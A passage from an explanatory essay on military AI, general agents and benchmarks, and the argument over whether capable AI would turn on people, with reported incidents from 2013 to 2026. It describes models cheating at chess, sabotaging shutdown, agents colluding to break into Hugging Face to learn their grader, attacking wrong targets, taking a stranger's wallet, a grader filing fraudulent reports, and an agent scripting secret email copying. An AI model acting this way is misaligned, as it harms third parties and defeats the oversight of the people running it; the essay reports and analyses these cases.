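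Neither Rivera's nor Payne's experiment included human players, so the 95% rate is not evidence that the models were more warlike than people would have been. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with more than a hundred national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed on overall strategy but differed significantly on particular actions. These differences are a reason for caution about substituting a model for human judgement, but they do not show that a model would start a war.

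Payne's results apply more directly to AI that advises officials than to AI that controls nuclear weapons. He did not suppose that governments would hand over that control. A model that consistently recommends escalation could influence a tired official in an emergency, even if that official makes the final decision.

### Trusting the machine's advice

People often accept a computer's recommendation without checking it properly, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. This can defeat the purpose of keeping a person in charge. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the software of an American Patriot air-defence battery wrongly classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The battery's crew had very little time, believed the computer and fired, killing both men in the jet.

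Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied the tendency to trust automated systems too much in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew almost nothing about AI were somewhat inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and those with more experience were less likely to do so. The participants were ordinary adults rather than soldiers in combat, but the result suggests that a brief training course could increase an officer's confidence in the software without improving their ability to spot its errors.

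The most serious recent allegations concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said that a system called Lavender had marked people as suspected militants, and that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. They believed the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, and a 20-second check is unlikely to catch those errors. The Israeli military rejected this description, telling the *Guardian* that it did not use AI to identify terrorists and that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources, according to Hindustan Times.

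If the officers' account is right, a human approved every strike and Lavender was not an autonomous weapon under either definition. But that approval may have protected very few people. To provide a useful check, a person needs time, independent information and the freedom to say no. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had enough of these in September 1983, when a warning system reported five American missiles on their way. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles and correctly reported a false alarm.

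### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. They accept that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons but disagree about whether to add binding rules specifically for these weapons.

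Support for such rules grew during 2026. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), the number of states favouring negotiations rose from over 40 to over 70 during a meeting in March. The convention's expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. The ICRC (2026) welcomed the draft's list of possible elements for an agreement but thought the draft needed several critical additions. In October, 163 states voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution calling for negotiations.

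The convention's review conference opened on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Halfway through the week, campaigners counted 98 countries in favour of one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, Khaama Press reports. Washington and Moscow had argued for years that existing law was enough. Campaigners mainly blamed Russia for that week's obstruction.

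The talks overran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November and ended in a compromise that *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes as softened. The expert group has two years to "elaborate" an international instrument. It will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which may or may not be a binding treaty. According to Anews, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Beatrice Fihn, who runs the advocacy group Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

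Nakamitsu was right that the group's task had changed, because it now has to draft an instrument rather than discuss possible elements of one. But the countries that resisted binding rules in November can resist them again in 2028, and the consensus rule will still give each of them a veto.

The content of any new rules is also unsettled. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on weapons that target people might not have covered the Zaporizhzhia drone, whose software was apparently looking for propane tanks. Inspectors would also struggle to enforce a rule that allowed last-mile autonomy but banned self-targeting, because both kinds of drone can have the same body, camera and computer and may differ only in their software. In Zaporizhzhia, the evidence was recovered from wreckage after the strike, and only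 because the attackers had left the computer unencrypted.

States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the same convention had failed to produce a ban. Many countries gave up the weapons because of those treaties, but the United States and Russia joined neither.

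## From single games to general agents, 2022 to 2026

The drone that hit Zaporizhzhia could recognise only a few kinds of object, and KataGo can play only Go, but other AI systems became much broader over the same years. By late 2026 a single system could write software, find figures in a company's accounts and work out the rules of a game it had never seen. That is a large step towards breadth, the first of the five conditions for a Terminator scenario, and it came mainly from training on text.

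Researchers had also tried to build general agents through games and robots. In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could attempt 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, describing pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm. But Gato learned its games by imitating recordings of agents that could already play them, so someone had to train those specialist agents first.

### Reading first, then practising

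A large language model starts as a neural network that predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Its training text covers medicine, law, cooking and computer code, and predicting all of this well takes some grasp of each subject. Because the network learns from text, nobody has to build a simulator for each subject. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot based on such a model, and the public found that one program could draft a letter, explain a poem and correct computer code, though it made elementary mistakes in problems that took several steps.

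From 2024 AI companies reduced those mistakes with reinforcement learning, the method behind the Atari player and AlphaZero. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version in January 2025. The model tries a maths problem several times, writing out its reasoning each time, and software checks the answers. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Training then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

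advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose one of four attempts is correct and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 = 1.7, and each wrong one has −0.6. Training then makes the words of the correct attempt more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. This kind of training raised the score of DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero on a hard American school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%.

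The checking software serves the same purpose as the score in a game, but the language models could not start from random output. AlphaZero could start with random moves because even two terrible players eventually finish a game. A program that strung words together at random would almost never produce a correct proof, so it would have almost no rewards to learn from. Training on human writing first made the language models good enough to succeed sometimes. They also had no opponent, and most didn't use AlphaZero's tree search, although writing out a long chain of reasoning, trying approaches and dropping them, has a similar effect.

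These models still needed a clear score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs intelligence tests for AI, gives two conditions for automating a field with them. The model must already contain enough knowledge of the field, and there must be an exact way to check its answers. Programming meets both conditions, the second because code either passes a test or fails it. It also allows endless practice, and failed attempts in a test environment do no harm. AI has therefore advanced fastest in the work that most resembles a board game.

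Developers turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model writes a command, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as text or a picture. The model then writes its next command based on that result, and this cycle can repeat hundreds of times.

### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that models trained on human data were approaching the limits of what they could learn from it. They predicted that the next agents would acquire superhuman abilities mainly from their own experience. These agents would learn over months or years, and their rewards would come from measured results in the world instead of people's opinions of their answers.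 A health assistant's rewards, for example, could be based on its user's heart rate and sleep.

Their main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated around 100 million more through practice. AlphaProof is good evidence that experience can take a program beyond its human examples, but it had software that could check every proof. A health assistant might wait months to learn whether its advice had worked, and could hurt someone meanwhile. A low heart rate is not the same as good health, so the assistant could also run into the problem Wiener described in 1960. Silver and Sutton suggested that users' feedback could correct the measure of success as the agent learned.

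In a WIRED interview in April 2026, Silver repeated his view that human data limits language models, according to *The Shape of the Ask*. Progress since 2024 supports him on the value of practice. But the models that gained so much from practice had all trained on a vast amount of human writing first, so their progress doesn't show that practice could have replaced that training.

### Pokémon, chess and unfamiliar worlds

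Games remained convenient for comparing these general models with people. *Pokémon Red* and *Blue*, from 1996, are role-playing games that many children have finished. Players explore towns and caves, train a team of creatures and win eight badges before the final battles. They can take as long as they like over each decision, so quick reactions don't matter, but they need to remember where they have been and keep to a plan for about 25 to 30 hours.

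In February 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three badges in Pokémon Red. A version from the year before had failed to leave the house where the game begins. In a public broadcast, the newer model was stuck in one cave for about three days.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025, after 813 hours. A second run took about half as long. The model had a good deal of help from its harness, the software that connects a model to a game. An independent engineer wrote the harness and kept improving it during the first run. The harness read facts such as the player's position directly from the game's memory, maintained a written map of explored areas, and could run separate copies of Gemini to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles.

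Newer models needed less time and less help. In August 2025 GPT-5 finished *Pokémon Red* in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten *FireRed*, a remake, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 also beat the remake, using a harness that took screenshots. Pokémon is still a lenient test of how well a model handles unfamiliar situations, because the internet is full of guides to it.

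At chess, general models were far behind dedicated programs. Kaggle, a competition website owned by Google, held a tournament for eight language models in August 2025. One of them, Kimi K2, lost all four games of its match because it kept proposing illegal moves. The winner was o3, and Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, guessed its rating at about 1200, which is typical of a casual player. Stockfish has a rating of around 3600. The rating formula converts a gap between two players into an expected score:

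expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

With a gap of 2,400 rating points, o3 could expect to score about one point in a million games. This estimate is rough because computers and people have separate rating lists. Language models have also improved since then. But a general agent that has to win at chess can also download Stockfish and copy its moves, and knowing when to use a narrow tool is part of broad competence.

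In November 2025, DeepMind presented SIMA 2, a general agent for three-dimensional games. The agent sees only the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse. A person types an instruction, and Gemini, the language model inside the agent, works out how to follow it. SIMA 2 completed many more tasks than its predecessor in several games that DeepMind had kept out of training, including the Viking survival game *ASKA*. It could apply what it had learned about mining in one game to harvesting in another. It also followed instructions in worlds that another DeepMind program had just generated.

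SIMA 2 also practised new games on its own, with Gemini setting the tasks and scoring the attempts. This is close to what Silver and Sutton had in mind. DeepMind admitted that the agent struggled with long tasks, had a short memory and lacked precision with the controls. Still, it transferred what it learned between games in a way that DQN and AlphaZero had not.

### Small games without instructions

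In a famous game, an AI that uses a guidebook fluently can look the same as one that is really learning. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games that its own studio invented for this test. Each is played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, using at most five keys, an undo command and clicks on cells. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

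Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize tests the leading models on 55 others, which it keeps private so that nobody can practise on them. It scores each level by how many actions the player needed:

level score = (actions a typical successful person needed ÷ actions the AI needed)²

If a typical person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25%. If it needs 40, it scores about 6%, and the testers stop it after 50. An AI that needs fewer actions than the person can earn a small bonus. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so an AI that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 = 40%.

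ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games in which at least two of them completed every level, so the figure doesn't mean that everyone can solve every game. The comparison is still fairly demanding for the AI, because the typical number of actions it is measured against comes only from people who finished the level.

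At the launch the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.5%. Matching people on just the first level of every game would have earned several per cent. Researchers disagree about why the score was so low. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the models had no trouble seeing the grid, since Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game when it ran in a harness designed with such games in mind. On another game it scored 0% with or without that harness. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) attributes the failures more to perception than to planning. *DiG-bench* (2026) adds some support for this view. It recreated five of the games with short strings of text instead of pictures, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the models.

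Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in the summer. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. OpenAI then pointed out that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. Sol scored 38.3% with two settings that kept its reasoning and summarised older parts of the game, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepted such settings provided they were available to all customers and had not been developed for the benchmark.

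### Two scores for one model

When GPT-6 Astra appeared in September 2026, ARC Prize therefore tested it in two harnesses. ARC Prize's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the model's best score as 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

The Standard harness treats every company's model alike. In it, Astra could carry its own notes from one move to the next but lost the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter used OpenAI's own features to preserve that reasoning and compress long histories. The adapter made more difference than the level of reasoning effort. With it, Astra scored 96.7% at the "none" effort setting, well above its best result in the Standard harness.

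The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing models from different companies, while the 99.9% better reflects what Astra can do in normal use, when it keeps its train of thought between moves as a human player does. With the adapter and at its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels. It wrote its own compact notation for the positions of objects and the steps of its plans. The 99.9% run was expensive, at about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game. ARC Prize had paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

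Other models have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists several scores above 97% from October and November. These apparently used provider adapters, since the GPT-6 entry matches its adapter score. The newer Standard scores in this table come from Faisal (2026), a December news report in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Provider Adapter | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 99.9% | 62.7% |
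| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 100% | 70.3% |

Many smaller or cheaper models from the same months still score below 6%, including some that reach around 90% on ARC Prize's first test, a set of static puzzles.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is general AI, and it said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system is. Its definition of general AI requires a system to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and the games cover a tiny part of that. The games always respond in the same way to the same action, have a definite end and share one format, while real work often has none of these properties.

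A competition for smaller systems supports this caution. Faisal reports that entries had to run offline on a single graphics processor and that the winner scored 72.56%. It played a different private set of games from Astra, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. But nobody would call the winning program a general AI, so its score suggests that people can build a system specially for this kind of game.

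Large companies may have done something similar with their general models. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that they had trained on material from the two earlier ARC tests, because Gemini 3 used the tests' standard colour codes though its instructions didn't include them. A company could also generate huge numbers of imitation games for training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which Opus 5 improved much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. When one game combined its rules in an unusual way, Opus 5 did worse than the previous version. These results are consistent with training on similar games but don't prove it, and nobody has published the same check for Astra.

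Despite these doubts, the change is large. The CoinRun agents of 2018 needed thousands of practice levels to cope with new levels of the same game, whereas Astra worked out unfamiliar games while playing them for the first time.

### How long a task an AI can finish

Games are a poor guide to paid work, so METR, an independent organisation in California that evaluates AI, measures agents on practical tasks, most of them in software. It records how long skilled people take over each task and how often an AI succeeds. It then fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

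chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^k)

The horizon is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and k describes how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. If the horizon is 60 minutes and k is 1, the AI has a 50% chance at a one-hour task, 80% at a 15-minute task and 20% at a four-hour task. These lengths are how long the tasks take a human, and the AI may need only a few minutes.

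The next table gives METR's original estimates for four models released in 2025.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 hours 42 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |

Opus 4.5 could complete some much longer tasks than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it was no more reliable on short ones. The last column is more useful to an employer who needs work to be right 80% of the time, and even that rate is far too low for many jobs.

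METR revised its tasks in January 2026, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 137 minutes to 214. The 50% horizon later reached about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Too few of the tasks take a person that long, and a model that passes nearly all of them fails too few to show where its success rate drops to half, so the true figure for Mythos Preview could be 20 hours or 100.

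A long horizon also doesn't mean that an AI can replace someone for that many hours. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and software can usually score the result. The people METR times are often new to the problem, and a colleague who knew the project would be faster.

### Office work

OSWorld, a test from 2024, measures whether an agent can operate an ordinary computer. Its 369 tasks include editing a spreadsheet, changing a setting and moving information between programs. A script checks whether the resulting files and settings are correct. The best model at the time completed 12% of the tasks, compared with 72% for computer-science students. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the test. An agent can solve some of the tasks by writing code, with little use of the mouse or screen, so the score partly measures programming.

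A score like this doesn't show how consistent an agent is. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cites OpenAI's result on a test of finding the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. A system that was right 91% of the time on every question would score about the same (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62). That level of accuracy would be impressive in an assistant whose work somebody checks, but worrying in one that pays invoices unsupervised.

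The best agents are now broad by any ordinary standard. One model can handle law, mathematics, programming and unfamiliar games, which would have seemed close to general AI in 2016. People who think general AI must be as dependable as a human, or able to master any job as a human newcomer would, can reasonably say that this model falls short.

Nearly all of this ability is confined to computers, where an agent receives exact information, can often undo its mistakes and doesn't have to handle physical objects. None of the scores is evidence that Astra could cook a meal or repair a drone. But people run banks, order goods, give instructions to staff and control machinery through computers, and an agent with the right passwords could do the same.

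## Would a capable machine turn on people? The argument and the incidents, 2008 to 2026

Whether an agent would act against the people who gave it their passwords depends on its purposes, another of the five conditions for a Terminator scenario. The serious argument that it might do so starts with a machine that is only trying to do its job, and doesn't assume that the machine hates people or wants to live.

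### Why a harmless goal may not be safe

The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in a short conference paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), that a machine with a harmless goal can still be dangerous. He thought that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety.

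A chess robot can't win games after someone switches it off, so staying on serves its goal. More computing power would help it find better moves, and money would buy computing power. It would win fewer games if someone gave it a different goal, so preventing that also serves its current one. By the same reasoning, anyone who might interfere with a machine built to cure a disease or make a profit is an obstacle to its goal.

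Researchers call staying switched on and gaining resources instrumental goals because they help a machine reach its other goals. Omohundro called them drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He added that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, so it would not necessarily conclude that people matter. In his best-known example, a machine built to make paper clips turns everything within reach into paper clips. Bostrom also warned that such a machine might behave well while people could still stop it.

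Stuart Russell's version is a robot that fetches coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead, so it has a reason to stay alive even though nobody programmed a survival instinct. Suppose that delivering the coffee earns a reward of 1, that nothing else matters to the robot, and that there is a 1% chance a person will switch it off on the way. If the robot leaves the person alone, its average reward is 0.99. If it can disable the person at no cost, its average reward is 1, so that is the better plan. More generally, with p as the chance that the person switches it off and c as the cost of disabling the person, the robot does best to disable the person whenever:

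p > c

### The reply from evolution

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published the best-known reply, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, in Scientific American in 2019. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Our cleverer primate ancestors used their intelligence to gain status and have more offspring. AI has not been through natural selection, they argued, so it has no survival instinct unless someone builds one in.

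LeCun and Zador pointed out that the drive to dominate varies even among intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance. Female orangutans do not seek dominance at all. LeCun and Zador still thought armed forces would almost certainly use AI in weapons, and that at worst armies of superintelligent robots might fight a world war under human command.

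This is a good answer to films in which a machine wakes up wanting power, but not to Omohundro, whose argument about a chess robot doesn't depend on the robot having instincts.

### The public exchange of 2019

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Russell and others responded. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion. Russell described his coffee robot and called its behaviour "a simple mathematical observation" that did not depend on any emotion.

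LeCun objected that only very foolish people would give a powerful machine such a bare goal, and compared this to building cars without brakes. He did not dispute the mathematics. In the formula above, a large c corresponds to the brakes. If the robot loses 5 points for harming a person, disabling the person scores −4 on average, so the robot leaves them alone. LeCun added that designers could correct the goal when problems appeared, that the robot's reason to protect itself would vanish once the coffee arrived, and that any machine is vulnerable to physical attack. If all else failed, he argued, a second machine designed only to stop the first would win, because specialised machines beat general ones.

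Zador doubted that attacking people would often be the best plan, because they might retaliate, which also raises c. He wrote that a robot powerful enough to ignore that risk would have gentler options, such as a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent. A penalty for harming people does not rule out the force field, because the designers would have to anticipate every method the machine might use.

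LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that competent people had put the wrong goal into a very powerful system, while LeCun saw it as proof that people notice such mistakes and fix them.

Russell's remedy is to build machines that are unsure what people want. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the coffee is worth 1 to the person and a 10% chance that it is worth −2, perhaps because they are allergic to it. If the robot disables its off switch and delivers the coffee, it scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 on average. If it leaves the switch alone, and the person uses it only when the coffee would do harm, it scores 0.9. The robot therefore has a reason to let people stop it, provided it remains unsure and the person judges well.

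Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, summarised the argument as a dispute about how much risk to accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance that people can work out how to give machines the right values, while Russell would not accept a 0.1% chance of failure when human survival was at stake.

Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, thought both sides had missed the main question, which was how probable it is that seeking power is the best way to reach a goal, or that training produces a system that seeks power. He and several colleagues later published a proof about the first probability. To illustrate, if switching off leads to one outcome and staying on leaves a choice of nine others, and an agent's goal is equally likely to favour any of the ten, then staying on is better for 90% of goals. But developers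 do not pick goals at random, so the proof does not give the probability for a trained system.

| What they disagree about | LeCun and Zador | Russell and Bengio | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether people will state goals badly | Competent designers will include safeguards | Competent companies already get goals wrong | How often skilled developers reward the wrong behaviour |
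| Whether people can correct mistakes in time | They can change a machine's goal as problems appear | Stronger systems leave less warning and do more damage | Whether problems return after repairs |
| Whether machines will seek power | Instrumental goals are weak, and attacking people is risky | A fixed goal is enough to produce them | Whether agents seek access or survival that nobody asked for |
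| Whether other machines can keep order | A specialised defender would win | The defender's goal may be wrong too | Whether AI supervisors are reliable |

LeCun also wrote in 2019 that nobody knew how to build a machine that could invent new ways of reaching a goal in the real world, although many machines could in games. That was fair at the time, but agents based on language models now invent new ways of reaching goals on computer networks.

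### Programs that exploited the score

For years, programs have found unintended ways to score in games. In 2013 a programmer named Tom Murphy wrote one that learned to play Nintendo games by making certain numbers in the console's memory go up. It was terrible at Tetris, and it paused the game just before losing and left it paused. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. In 2018 a program built by researchers in Freiburg found a bug in the Atari game Q*bert that was worth almost a million points.

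None of these programs broke a rule anyone had given them. Their makers had rewarded something other than what they wanted, as Wiener had feared, and the programs had no information about the difference.

In February 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit in California, told several language models to win against a strong chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%, in some cases by altering the record of the position. o1-preview won about 6% of its games by cheating. Two older models did not try to cheat until the researchers hinted that ordinary play would fail. The instructions did not mention fair play, so the models may have treated the task as a puzzle with any solution allowed.

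Such doubts apply less to practical work. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes models that cheated on METR's tests even though their written reasoning showed they recognised that the user did not want this.

Palisade also tested whether models would let people switch them off. In May 2025 o3 sabotaged a shutdown program in seven of 100 runs despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, and it did so more often without that instruction. This looks like the coffee robot, but Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a simpler explanation. The model had been told to finish a set of problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing them. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped. The evidence for a survival drive was therefore weak, though it is not reassuring that the model needed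 very careful wording to accept shutdown reliably.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills on a set of practice programs, in what it believed was a closed environment. The instructions for each task named one weakness to use and ruled out other methods.

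OpenAI gave three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, access to the agents' messages and to about 1,300 records of their work, including their written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and roughly 700 joined the attack. About 95% of these agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

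Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by the permitted method. They soon learned to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that OpenAI's scoring software would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they hoped to find out from Hugging Face's files how the software worked. The table lists the reasons found in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have more than one reason.

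| Apparent reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring software, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Passwords or shared computing resources | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A chance to reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents were wrong about the scoring software, which did not read their records. They could have got full marks by just handing in the answers.

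These findings have limits. The material was far too much for three people to read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They had no time to check in detail how Sol had sorted the agents' reasons, and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI had the right to remove confidential information from their report, though they wrote that it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. A model's written reasoning also may not fully explain its behaviour.

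The attack supports part of Omohundro's argument. The agents had an ordinary goal, a good test score, and they looked for passwords and computing resources because these might help them achieve it. The attack gives much less support to the idea of a universal drive for self-protection. Several agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that other agents could learn from the results. One with plenty of working time left hesitated, but other agents persuaded it to go ahead.

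Russell's side also gains some support for its argument about badly stated goals. OpenAI's staff are not stupid, and their instructions ruled out the methods the agents tried, but the scoring software would have rewarded cheating. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), Bengio argued in September that automated graders had probably rewarded successful cheating in earlier training and so made it more likely.

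Wijk and colleagues report that the agents' reasoning shows they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, according to a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong. Greenblatt (2026) notes that the agents tried hard to fool the scoring software but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she personally considered the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get.

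### Incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. In each, people had mistakenly left a model connected to the internet during a hacking test. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded the business's user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems installed. An early version of Opus 4.6 read a stranger's personal information, and an internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping.

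Anthropic's staff had asked these models to attack a target, and they attacked the wrong one. That makes these incidents more like accidents than OpenAI's were, although the difference matters little to a business that loses its records. In separate work published in August, the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases in which models tried to get results by manipulating people. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

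METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted a record 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August. More people were using agents by then, and more were looking for misbehaviour, so the count does not prove that individual agents had become less reliable.

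Some incidents look like a search for resources. In December 2025 researchers working with ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, noticed that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's models found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to pay for something its task required. Its written reasoning included doubts about whether this was ethical, but then described the money as "effectively abandoned".

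### What OpenAI's repairs achieved

LeCun expected people to correct bad behaviour as it appeared. OpenAI tried this, with mixed results. It tightened security after the attack on Hugging Face, but on 20 September another agent escaped its test environment. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the earlier upgrades as insufficient. A few days later Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

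Many incidents came to light only months after they happened. By mid-October OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19, most from May or June. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had blocked its first request. The company says it has since cut models off from the live internet during training and testing, improved its grading and extended its monitoring.

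The most recent incident on that page, from 6 October, raises doubts about LeCun's proposal to have machines police machines. An AI model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports on what it had found. Another automated grader had failed to object consistently to the hospital-data download. LeCun had specialised defenders in mind, but companies use graders like these to supervise their AI.

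In an earlier group of disclosures, covered by Forlini (2026) in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, OpenAI described an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". Language models learn from human writing, including a lot of science fiction, and can produce rebellious-sounding phrases like this without a lasting aim behind them.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that it lost control of agents at least 80 times in internal tests and disclosed only 27 of the cases, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). He also alleges that some agents gained administrator rights over critical OpenAI systems, and that the pause in training after the September escape lasted only five days.

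Two days later OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspected the behaviour was a side effect of training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, but was not certain.

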